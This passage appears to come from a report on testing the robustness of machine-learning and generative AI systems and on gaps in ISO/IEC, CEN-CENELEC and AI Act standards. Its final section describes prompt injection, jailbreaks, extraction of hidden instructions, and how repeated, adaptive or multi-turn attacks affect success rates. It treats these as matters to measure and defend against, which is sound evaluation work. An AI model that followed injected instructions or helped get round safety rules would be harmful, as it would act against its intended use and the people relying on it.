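The six original customers form 15 pairs. Six pairs shared a group before the error and all 15 do after it, so six share a group in both groupings. The number expected by chance is 6 × 15 / 15 = 6, and the maximum is the average of 6 and 15, or 10.5. The adjusted Rand index is therefore (6 − 6) / (10.5 − 6) = 0, down from 1 for identical groupings. The new grouping contains no information about the old one, but the plain Rand index, the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, would be 0.4, which looks like partial success.

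The **breakdown point** is the smallest share of bad data that can move a result arbitrarily far. If the clerk had typed a million, one of the centres would have moved to a million. *Robust Bregman Clustering* (Brécheteau, Fischer and Levrard, 2018) gives the breakdown point of plain k-means as 1/(n + 1) for n good points, which is one in seven here and close to zero for a large shop. A standard would have to specify whether bad points are added to the good ones, as here, or replace them, as some statisticians do. With replacement, the ordinary mean has a breakdown point of 1/n (*Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*).

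### Trimmed k-means

Trimmed k-means, which *Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021) dates to 1997, leaves out a fixed share of the points. In each round, it drops the points farthest from their centres and recalculates the centres from the rest. If it may drop one of the seven customers, the best solution drops the customer at 100 and restores the original groups.

The algorithm doesn't always find that solution. It starts from randomly chosen points, and if 100 is one of them, that point's distance to its own centre is zero, so the algorithm never drops it. The squared error is then 110.8 instead of 4. Brécheteau and colleagues therefore used 20 random starts in their experiments on artificial data.

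Trimming can also remove the wrong points. Suppose a shop's data contain 90 regular customers, 4 wholesale buyers, and 6 identical faulty records far from both groups. If the algorithm may drop 6 points, it gets a lower squared error by keeping the faulty records as a separate group and dropping the wholesale buyers and two outlying regular customers than by dropping the faulty records. Brécheteau and colleagues show that a small real group can in this way lower the breakdown point well below the share of points the algorithm drops.

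Whether a point is noise can depend on the purpose. One of the paper's tests grouped 189 pieces of text by four novelists together with 5 pieces from Barack Obama's speeches and 15 from the Bible. The paper treats the additions as noise but notes that they could also be seen as two small clusters. A provider that trims should therefore record how many points it drops and have someone look at them, because the points a shop drops, for example, may include its best customer.

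### A stable clustering can still be wrong

A tester who has no correct groups to compare against can still check whether the algorithm gives similar groups on slightly different data. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* is an early proposal for doing this. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes a general procedure in which the tester draws random subsamples of the data or adds noise to it, clusters each version and averages the differences between the results. Researchers mostly use this procedure to choose the number of clusters, on the theory that the right number gives the most stable groups.

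A clustering with the wrong number of groups can be just as stable as one with the right number. Suppose a shop's customers buy about 1, 11 or 31 items a month, and the shop asks for two groups. The best solution puts the customers who buy about 1 and about 11 items together, because they are closest, and it will do so on practically every large sample. Von Luxburg sets out a proof that, with enough data, an ideal k-means algorithm is stable for any number of clusters unless several solutions are equally good, for example because the data are symmetric.

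She considers this result partly an artefact of assuming an algorithm that always finds the best solution. The real algorithm can reach different solutions depending on where it starts, and does so more often when it has to split a true group. She therefore expects unstable results from too many clusters, stable results from the right number, and either from too few. The proofs for the real algorithm cover only the simple case of two well-separated groups on a line.

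The real algorithm can still give misleading results. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) applied k-means to data from two elongated clouds of points. The resampling methods all gave four clusters, while the paper's own method, which adds noise to the points, gave two. The shape of the clouds probably matters, since k-means suits round groups of roughly equal size (*A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis*, 2008).

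The objection matters less for a robustness standard than for choosing the number of clusters, because robustness concerns whether the result holds after a change, and resampling measures that. But stable groups can still be useless, so the provider also needs evidence of their value, for example that offers designed for a group sell better to its members.

Von Luxburg warns that a large perturbation can destroy the structure in the data, while a tiny one makes any result look stable. Instability also tends to rise with the number of clusters, even in data without groups, so a threshold that is reasonable for two clusters may be too strict for ten.

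### Missed faults and false alarms

An anomaly detector can fail by missing a fault or by raising a false alarm. For example, a simple detector might monitor a pump whose temperature averages 50 degrees in normal operation, with a standard deviation of 2. It raises an alarm above 56 degrees, three standard deviations over the average. A common fault adds 7 degrees. The table shows what happens if the temperatures are normally distributed.

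| Situation | Normal readings flagged | Faulty readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 0.13% | 69% |
| Summer, all readings 2 degrees higher | 2.3% | 93% |
| Winter, all readings 2 degrees lower | 0.003% | 31% |
| A tenth of the training readings were faulty | Almost none | 12% |

With one reading a minute, the summer drift increases false alarms from about 2 a day to 33, and the operators may start to ignore them. In winter the detector raises almost no false alarms but misses more than two-thirds of the faulty readings.

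The bottom row shows the effect of contaminated training data. The faulty readings raise the average to 50.7 and the standard deviation to 2.9, which moves the alarm level to 59.4 degrees. A provider that counted only false alarms would think the detector had improved.

AUROC, the usual measure in anomaly detection research, would not reveal any of this. It is 99.3% in all four rows because it does not depend on the alarm level. A single F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of faults found), can also hide the difference. A detector with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but misses four times as many faults.

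### Experiments with contaminated training data

Developers often assume that their training data contain no anomalies, but they would need a working detector to make sure.

Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, trained seven image-based detectors on data to which they had added 10% anomalies. On ViSA, a set of industrial product images, the best detector had an AUROC of 86.6%, while another, PatchCore, had only 27.2%. PatchCore did worse than random guessing, usually rating defective products as more normal than faultless ones.

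The design of the test probably explains much of this. PatchCore stores features of its training images and compares new images with them. The researchers copied the planted images from the test set, so PatchCore had already stored these defects as normal when it was tested on them. The setup is harsh but plausible, since a machine may well fail in the same way before and after training. *IMPACT* (2026) likewise found that detectors tend to miss anomalies that resemble the contamination in their training data. A standard should therefore require separate results for faults that could have been in the training data and for new kinds of fault.

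Other experiments show that the choice of detector matters. In *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), which used 57 datasets, contamination made one modern family of detectors perform worse than every classical method in the comparison. These detectors learn to give a low anomaly score to every training example, including the anomalies.

Cleaning the data first can improve anomaly detection. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) briefly trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They measured how much each example's reconstruction quality fluctuated during the first ten rounds of training and removed the examples with unusual fluctuations. Across 8 detectors and 10 datasets, this raised the F1 score by 11.2% on average.

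The method kept at least 90% of the normal examples, but it removes some even when the data are clean. If the removed examples are rare but normal events, the detector may later raise false alarms about similar events. The method also worked poorly when contamination was very high, and one of the detectors sometimes got worse after cleaning.

How much contamination to test depends partly on how it is counted. Patra and Ben Taieb report that studies usually cover 0% to 20%, and that the median share of anomalies in a common collection of 57 datasets is 5%. But *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) describes a benchmark in which about 74% of the training windows (short stretches of a longer recording) contain an anomaly. The two figures are compatible because a window can contain an anomaly even when few of its readings are anomalous. If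 1% of readings are anomalous at random, 63% of 100-reading windows contain at least one.

### Embeddings and the models that use them

The individual numbers in an embedding mean little, so a test that measures how much they change can mislead. If a developer rotates all embeddings together, every number changes but all the distances stay the same, and a search returns the same results. A more useful test checks whether each item keeps its nearest neighbours.

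Suppose a job site shows each applicant the ten vacancies whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of their CV. If a typo in the CV replaces two of the ten, the old and new lists overlap by 80%. Not every replacement is a failure, because the vacancies in tenth and eleventh place may suit the applicant equally well. The tester can therefore ignore swaps between vacancies at nearly the same distance from the CV.

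Stable neighbours do not guarantee stable decisions in a later model. For example, a recruitment model might compute a score from the same embedding, and applicants who score above 0.5 get an interview. An applicant whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 because of a typo loses the interview, even if all ten neighbouring vacancies stay the same. Another applicant could lose half the neighbours and still get an interview with a score of 0.9. The developer of the embedding model can test whether the neighbours are stable, but testing the decisions requires knowledge of the later model.

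Patra and Ben Taieb's experiments give an idea of how much a later system can inherit. They combined their detectors with CLIP, a model that produces comparable embeddings for images and text. CLIP rates an image by whether its embedding is closer to the embeddings of descriptions of normal items or of defective ones. The table shows the AUROC of one detector, Reverse Distillation, on two sets of images.

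| Images | Detector alone | CLIP alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 66.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Industrial products (RealIAD) | 89.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

The same embeddings improved the detector's results on one task and worsened them on the other. Patra and Ben Taieb attribute such losses to relying too heavily on the weaker source, and a version that sets the balance automatically reached 72.8% on the industrial images. The comparison involved a change of task rather than a small perturbation, but it shows why a good test result for an embedding model in one domain is weak evidence of how well a system that uses it will perform in another.

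### What the standards offer

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers autoencoders and most modern embedding models because they are neural networks, but it does not cover k-means. For models in its scope, some of the draft of Part 3 is usable, such as the tests that need no correct answers. The draft names no measure for comparing two groupings or two lists of neighbours, but the bootstrap resampling that ISO/IEC describe can also test clustering stability if the tester compares the groupings with the adjusted Rand index.

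The draft refers to ISO/IEC TS 4213 for clustering metrics. This looks like a mistake at first, because the 2022 edition listed in the draft's bibliography is titled *Assessment of machine learning classification performance*. Its table of contents (ISO, 2022) covers binary, multi-class and multi-label classification and has no clause on clustering.

The reference fits the revision, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, which ISO describes as covering classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. The revision is to become a full international standard and replace the 2022 technical specification. The project was under way by July 2024, and ISO (2026) registered the draft on 29 May 2026. The draft has since gone out to national standards bodies for comment, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026) lists a July 2026 edition. Until the revision is published, Part 3 refers testers of clustering models to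 a document whose published edition doesn't cover those models.

The revision covers performance measurement, so it may not solve the problem of robustness. That depends on which metrics it includes. A shop that has no correct groups to compare against can't use metrics that require them. Other metrics score how compact and well separated the groups are, but these scores can rise when the grouping gets worse. The silhouette score, for example, compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. For the six original customers, it rises from 0.87 to 0.93 after the clerk's error, because the 100 is so far away. A test for a performance drop would record an improvement, even though the adjusted Rand index falls to 0.

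The scope does not mention anomaly detection or embeddings. A tester with labelled faults can treat an anomaly detector as a two-class classifier and use the precision and recall measures in the 2022 edition. The clause on recommendation may help with lists of nearest neighbours from embeddings.

### A specification for each task

A standard could define the five elements separately for each task. The numbers below are illustrative.

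**Clustering a shop's customers**

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Customers with at least five purchases in the past year |
| Perturbation | Recalculating the groups on random 80% samples, and after adding 1% of records with realistic typing errors |
| Robustness property | Customers who were together stay together |
| Measurement | Adjusted Rand index on the customers present in both versions |
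| Threshold | At least 0.9 in 95 of 100 repetitions of each test |

The provider should fix the number of groups and the share of trimmed points before the test, and show separately that the groups are useful.

**Detecting faults in a pump**

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Readings from one type of pump at outdoor temperatures from −10 to 35 degrees |
| Perturbation | Seasonal drift, and training data in which up to 10% of readings are faulty |
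| Robustness property | The detector still finds faults without raising many more false alarms |
| Measurement | Share of faults found and share of normal readings flagged, at the alarm level used in practice |
| Threshold | At most 5 percentage points fewer faults found, and at most 0.3% of normal readings flagged |

The simple detector above would fail in summer because of its false alarms and in winter because of the faults it misses. The provider could fix both problems by measuring the pump's temperature relative to the surrounding air.

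**Matching CVs with vacancies**

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | CVs and vacancies in English, up to three pages long |
| Perturbation | Typing errors in up to 2% of words, and changes in layout |
| Robustness property | The nearest vacancies stay the same, and so do the decisions of each later model |
| Measurement | Share of the ten nearest vacancies that remain, and share of decisions that change |
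| Threshold | At least 80% of vacancies remain on average, and at most 1% of decisions change |

If the developer updates the embedding model, the job site has to recalculate the embeddings of all stored vacancies, because distances between old and new embeddings are meaningless. It also has to retest every model that uses the embeddings, even those whose own code has not changed.

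## Generative models under ordinary variation in their input

A generative model can give two different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. It can also word the same answer in many ways. A test that requires the output to stay the same would therefore fail most language models even when the prompt is unchanged.

Turning the randomness off only partly solves the problem. Developers do this by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely token. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran tasks five times at temperature zero and still got varying results. They attribute this to causes such as rounding and the number of requests a server handles at once. Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. And if customers use the model with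 randomness on, a test with it off assesses a different system from the one they use.

### Disagreement by chance

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time when someone paraphrases the question. For simplicity, assume its wrong answer is always the same.

| Two answers compared | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|
| Both to the original | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% |
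| One to the original, one to the paraphrase | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% |
| Both to the paraphrase | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% |

A tester who compared one answer to the original prompt with one answer to its paraphrase would find that they disagree 34% of the time. But two answers to the unchanged prompt would disagree 18% of the time, so the paraphrase adds only 16 percentage points. A test therefore needs repeated answers to the unchanged prompt as a baseline.

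Extra disagreement can still miss a serious failure. If a model answers the original correctly half the time but never answers the paraphrase correctly, two answers to the original differ 50% of the time, and an answer to the original differs from an answer to the paraphrase just as often. The extra disagreement is therefore zero.

### Three workable properties

**Equal task success** means that the model succeeds about as often after the change, for example with a success rate at most 3 percentage points lower. The model above lacks this property because its success rate drops by 20 points. The property suits tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

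An average can hide changes on individual questions, so the tester should also report the share of questions the model gets right under every wording. That share depends on the number of wordings, so a standard has to specify that number. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering correctly under each wording would get all of them right 74% of the time with 6 wordings, but only 36% with 20.

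**Equal meaning** suits outputs such as the X-ray reports. A person or another language model judges whether each report implies the other. Checking only one direction isn't enough, because a report that mentions tuberculosis and a broken rib implies one that mentions only tuberculosis. Two reports can agree and both be wrong, so this property doesn't replace a check against the true diagnosis.

**A bounded distance between output distributions** suits tasks with no single correct answer. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of answers under the two versions. In the example above, it is 20 percentage points. When there are only two possible answers, a tester can estimate this distance just by checking whether pairs of answers match. In the example, two answers from the same version disagree 30% of the time on average, which is (18% +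 42%) / 2, and answers from different versions disagree 34% of the time. The difference is 4%, or 0.04, and its square root is the total variation distance, 0.2.

For longer texts, the tester first has to turn each output into something measurable. *AlienBench* (2026), a creative writing test in which models describe alien creatures, scores each output. Each model writes 10 responses to each of five rewordings of the prompt, and the researchers compare its mean scores with those for the original. A mean can miss a change in spread, for example if a model writes ten decent responses to the original prompt but five excellent and five terrible ones to a rewording.

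In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compare whole distributions of answers. They sent a financial advice chatbot 500 queries that differed only in what they implied about the customer, such as age or income. They measured eight features of the answers, including how cautious the advice was, and three differed significantly between groups. But their test passes any system without a statistically significant difference, so a provider could pass by sending very few queries. A better rule would require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within a set limit.

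### Correcting the judge

Suppose a language model judges whether generated X-ray reports contain the right findings, and a radiologist checks 500 of the same reports. The radiologist finds 20 wrong reports. The judge flags 40 reports, including 16 of the wrong ones and 24 correct ones. The judge's estimate of the failure rate is therefore 8% instead of 4%.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human checks to correct the judge's result on a larger set. In its simplest form, the tester subtracts the judge's average error. If that error is 4 percentage points and the judge flags 8% of another 10,000 reports, the corrected failure rate is 4%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this method, among others. It is guidance from NAAIMES, an international network on AI evaluation whose members include the EU, Japan and the United States.

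The corrected estimate here has a 95% margin of error of 2.1 points, compared with 1.7 from the radiologist's 500 checks alone. Adding this judge makes the estimate less precise because the judge makes more errors (28) than there are wrong reports (20). A judge that missed only 2 wrong reports and flagged only 5 correct ones would reduce the margin to 1.1 points.

Judge errors can also hide a loss of robustness. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. If the true success rate falls from 90% to 70%, the measured rate falls from 87% to 71%, a drop of 16 points instead of 20. The human checks should include answers to both original and changed prompts, because the judge may make different mistakes on each.

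NAAIMES also suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies 50 judge prompts to see whether features such as the role they assign to the judge affect agreement between models. Because the judge's instructions may matter, a standard should require testers to fix and record them as well as the judge's model and version.

### Rewording and typing errors

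Rabanser and colleagues tested how rewording affects agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The 15 models they tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May 2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files, and handled 26 airline customer service requests from the τ-bench benchmark.

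GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The researchers divided each agent's success rate on the rewritten tasks by its ordinary success rate and capped the score at 1.

Most of the leading models lost little on the customer service tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers say this is because an airline request allows few valid actions, while an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can end up searching for the wrong thing. The latest models were modestly more robust than older ones. Because the rewrites combine typos with other changes, the results don't show how much harm typos do on their own.

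Rewriting can also change the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger's "3 checked bags" become three bags "with me". An airline could take these for hand luggage, so a different booking might be correct. The example comes from a stronger style of rewriting that the main results don't use.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases more thoroughly, discarding near copies and using two automatic tests for equal meaning. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing. The researchers tested 13 models with sampling turned off. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, an older model from 2025. A question counts as having conflicting results if, for example, the model is right under one wording and wrong under another.

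| Benchmark | Correct, original wording | Correct, average of all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

Average accuracy changed by less than 5 points, but results conflicted on up to 30% of questions. The changes largely cancelled out because some wordings turned right answers into wrong ones and others did the reverse. A few of the conflicts may come from imperfect paraphrases or from the randomness that remains at temperature zero.

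Larger models and those that reasoned at length were usually more consistent. Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase each question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but some also guessed more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which would be worse overall for a medical system.

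Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's results, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation over 12 prompts. It is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

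The human check by Hua and colleagues supports the judge but also shows instability on individual questions. People graded answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates matter little. For the other 27%, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. This fits the findings of Faghih and colleagues, and it matters to patients because each gets a single report, which can be wrong even if average accuracy is stable.

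### Format, language and long inputs

According to Faghih and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move early language models' accuracy by up to 76 points.

Recent agents cope much better with some format changes. Rabanser and colleagues renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". Most models did almost as well as before. They also recovered well when tools failed at random. The researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice, which include updates to the software they use.

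When testing a model in several languages, a tester has to separate the model's ability from the quality of the translation. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examines the gaps between models' English and Spanish scores on multiple-choice questions. It scores each answer option by its best paraphrase instead of one fixed wording. In tests with three paraphrase generators, this reduced the gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on science questions and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on a sentence-completion test, so some of the apparent difference between languages came from the wording of the options. The effect also appeared in four larger models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

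Long inputs need a test that keeps the relevant facts the same but changes their position or the amount of irrelevant text around them. For example, a tester could move the mention of a patient's allergy from the first page of a medical history to the tenth.

Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, so their input can change even when the user's question doesn't. Paul and Nandy tested the financial advice chatbot on 500 fixed questions while its provider rebuilt the document collection each week. After three rebuilds, the share of answers with made-up information had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model had not changed. The test doesn't separate the effect of longer inputs from that of different documents, but it shows why a provider should retest after changing either.

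### Image generation

In the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool found counterexamples for 12 of the 21 problems on generated images of cars. The generators in those problems take numbers as input, while commercial ones usually take text. To test a text-based generator, a tester could compare the images it produces for "three red cups on a table" and "a table with three red cups on it". The images can differ in almost every pixel and both be right, so the tester should generate several from each prompt and count how many show three red cups.

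### Standards for text

ISO/IEC 42119-8 will cover "prompt-based text-to-text AI systems that utilize generative AI", such as chatbots and programs that write summaries. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), Singapore put the proposal forward at the SC 42 meeting it hosted in April 2026. The project had already begun on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. ISO lists it as an early-stage technical specification with a working-group draft.

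The proposal, published as BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, covers benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the interpretation of results. It lists risks such as made-up information, toxic content and bias, but not sensitivity to wording. According to the proposal, the specification will set out which concerns a test has to address but will not give technical numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. A tester could follow such a specification and still have to choose how many paraphrases to use and how large a drop in success to allow.

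ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language processing systems, is further along. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 23282* lists it as a committee draft in December 2025, and DIN (2026) lists an October 2026 edition of the draft international standard, which is the next stage. It defines metrics and sets requirements for using them and for the resources an evaluation needs. The European committee JTC 21 is also working on it, so it could become a European standard.

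ISO/IEC 23282 covers the quality of a system's results as evidence of "functional suitability". SC 42's quality model puts robustness under a separate heading, reliability. A provider could apply the standard's metrics before and after a perturbation and calculate the drop in scores, but the standard's scope doesn't mention perturbations or thresholds.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of its voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft focuses on measuring capabilities but says that many of its practices also apply to robustness, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. It discusses sensitivity to prompts and treats the number of repeated trials mainly as a trade-off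 between cost and uncertainty.

The Princeton researchers who carried out the agent tests want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also recommend systematic tests with reworded prompts, changed data formats and tool failures. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty and illustrates its methods with 22 language models on three benchmarks. These methods could help testers calculate the confidence intervals that a robustness threshold needs.

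### What images, audio and video still lack

The model that writes X-ray reports falls outside ISO/IEC 42119-8 because its input is an image. Generators of images, audio and video also fall outside it. Extending the standard would close this scope gap but leave a method gap, because a list of ways to paraphrase a sentence doesn't help test how a model responds to variation in X-rays.

Some broader projects include other media. The proposed ISO/IEC 25590 would give guidance on the quality of generative output, and its scope, as given in Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25590*, isn't limited to text. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, covers models that combine several media, but it leaves organisations to design their own assessments and choose the tests. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. It will first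 cover vision-language models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. These models typically read images and write text, so the tests would do little to cover image generators.

Each medium needs its own perturbations, properties to test and judges. A speech generator should pronounce a patient's name and dose correctly when the punctuation changes, but a judge that only reads a transcript won't detect an unintelligible accent. In a video, each frame can look right even though a person's coat changes colour from one frame to the next. A standard would have to require evidence that the judge can detect such errors.

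### Seven gaps in the AI Act

Paul and Nandy found seven places in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act where the requirements are hard to apply to generative systems.

| Gap | Article | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random output | 10 | The same input can give different outputs, so results are hard to reproduce |
| Training data | 11 and 53 | Companies that build on another developer's model have to check its data summary and document the data they add |
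| Updates | 9 | New prompts or documents can change a system's behaviour without clearly requiring a new conformity assessment |
| Human oversight | 14 | Agents can act faster than people can review their actions |
| Open-ended robustness | 15 | The output has no fixed range, and "appropriate levels" gives no number |
| New abilities | 9 | Providers can't list the risks of abilities they don't foresee |
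| Fairness | 10 | Bias can lie in the tone or emphasis of a text, with no decision to measure |

Random output would fit better under Article 15, which requires consistent performance, than under Article 10, which covers data. The gap concerning updates also affects robustness, as the chatbot's new documents show.

For open-ended robustness, they propose a formula for the minimum pass rate:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance).

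The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its documentation, the tolerance is the largest acceptable drop, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard. With a baseline of 95%, a tolerance of 5 points and a floor of 85%, the threshold is 90%. With the same tolerance and floor, a provider that claims a baseline of only 88% gets a threshold of 85%, so providers can lower their threshold by claiming less unless the floor is high. The provider has to record all three numbers so that an auditor can challenge them.

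Their robustness tests also consist of attacks, such as attempts to extract hidden instructions. Under Nolte and colleagues' interpretation of Article 15, such attacks belong to cybersecurity. The formula would also work for ordinary variation, but the provider would need other tests, such as checked paraphrases.

### A specification for generated output

A standard for generative models could keep the five elements of a robustness test and add two more: how many times to repeat each prompt and how to check the judge. The table gives two examples with illustrative numbers.

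| Element | X-ray reports | Product images |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Chest X-rays of adults, with up to 10 pages of medical history in English | English prompts for photos of up to five household objects |
| Perturbation | Five checked rewordings of the instruction, typos in 2% of the words in the history, and important facts moved to another page | Five checked rewordings, and typos in 2% of words |
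| Repetition | Five reports for each version, including the original | Ten images for each version, including the original |
| Robustness property | The report still contains the right findings | The image still shows the right objects in the right number and colours |
| Measurement | Rise in the share of wrong reports, and share of X-rays for which most reports are right under every version | Rise in the share of wrong images |
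| Judge | Language model, corrected with a radiologist's checks of 500 reports for each version | Vision-language model, corrected with human checks of 500 images for each version |
| Threshold | A rise of less than 3 points, and at least 90% of X-rays | A rise of less than 5 points |

The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rise should be below the threshold. Suppose the corrected share of wrong X-ray reports rises from 4% to 5% after a rewording. The margin of error on the rise is about 1.6 points with the better of the two judges described above, so the upper end is 2.6 points and the model passes this part of the test. With the weaker judge, the margin is about 3 points, so the upper end is 4 points and the model fails. To pass with that judge, the provider would need a radiologist to check more than 1,200 reports for each version instead of 500.

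## Deliberate attacks on generative models and agents

The rewordings in the test of X-ray reports all mean the same as the original instruction. But an attacker can write anything and wants a particular result, such as another patient's records. Adversarial robustness for a generative model is therefore the ability to avoid forbidden outputs and actions while someone is trying to cause them.

The usual definition of adversarial robustness for classifiers doesn't fit generative models and agents, because their outputs have no wrong labels to count and attackers aren't limited to small changes. The draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" compared with a typical one. But a message to a chatbot can be a successful attack without resembling any typical message.

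The draft covers such attacks under the name *prompt injection*, which means giving a model instructions that make it act against its intended use. It is direct if the attacker gives the instructions to the model, and indirect if the model finds them in a document or web page. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) treats *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get around a model's safety rules, as a special case of prompt injection.

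### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden result. Repeated attempts can succeed even when this rate is low. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 forbidden requests once each, and 10 succeed. Two very different models could give this result:

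| Model | After 1 attempt per request | After 100 attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance at each attempt | 10 requests succeed | About 634 succeed at least once |
| 10 requests always succeed and the others never do | 10 requests succeed | 10 succeed |

Only repeated attempts can distinguish the two models, so a standard has to specify the number of attempts. To keep the chance of a success in 100 independent attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be about 0.05% or less, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,800 attempts without a success. A provider can also block an account after 10 attempts, which lowers the chance of a success from 63% to just under 10% unless the attacker opens more accounts.

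The rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Some attackers can only send messages and read the answers, while others know how the defences work or have the model's weights. If a developer publishes the weights, the tester should assume attackers have them.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence after seeing how it responds, which tests with a fixed list of attacks miss. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues warn that relying on familiar attacks can produce misleading estimates of robustness (*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, 2026).

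The length of the exchange can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. The difference between the two success rates ranged from −35 to +55 percentage points across models, so some models were more vulnerable to single messages and others to conversations.

Tests of whether a model refuses forbidden requests should use requests that are actually harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses an evaluation that reported attack success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It calls this result misleading because many of the requests were not really harmful, so the models were not wrong to answer them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) studies how the number of attempts, the way testers combine results and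 the choice of judge can change the conclusions drawn from a single benchmark.

### prEN 18282: the European cybersecurity draft

The draft standard prEN 18282 supports the AI Act's requirement on attacks, Article 15(5). It is much further along in development than the European robustness standard. Its public enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC plans to publish it on 12 January 2027. It will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

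It applies to high-risk AI systems of every type, including generative ones. Clauses 5 to 9 cover how to describe the system's circumstances, find its vulnerabilities and threats, and decide which risks matter. Clause 10 covers measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial attacks, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each problem. Clause 11 covers testing, and clause 12 covers documentation.

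Generative models have their own clause, 10.6, but it is only about a page long and lacks these five headings. The testing clause has more promising headings, including the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. But the last two together take up only one page, which leaves little room for separate thresholds for different types of model. According to the scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, but these could still leave the provider to set its own threshold.

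The draft's introduction acknowledges that security techniques "cannot be equally mature or available for all AI system types". If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible for a fast-moving field, but it leaves providers to find the missing methods themselves.

Two of the draft's definitions could also cause disputes:

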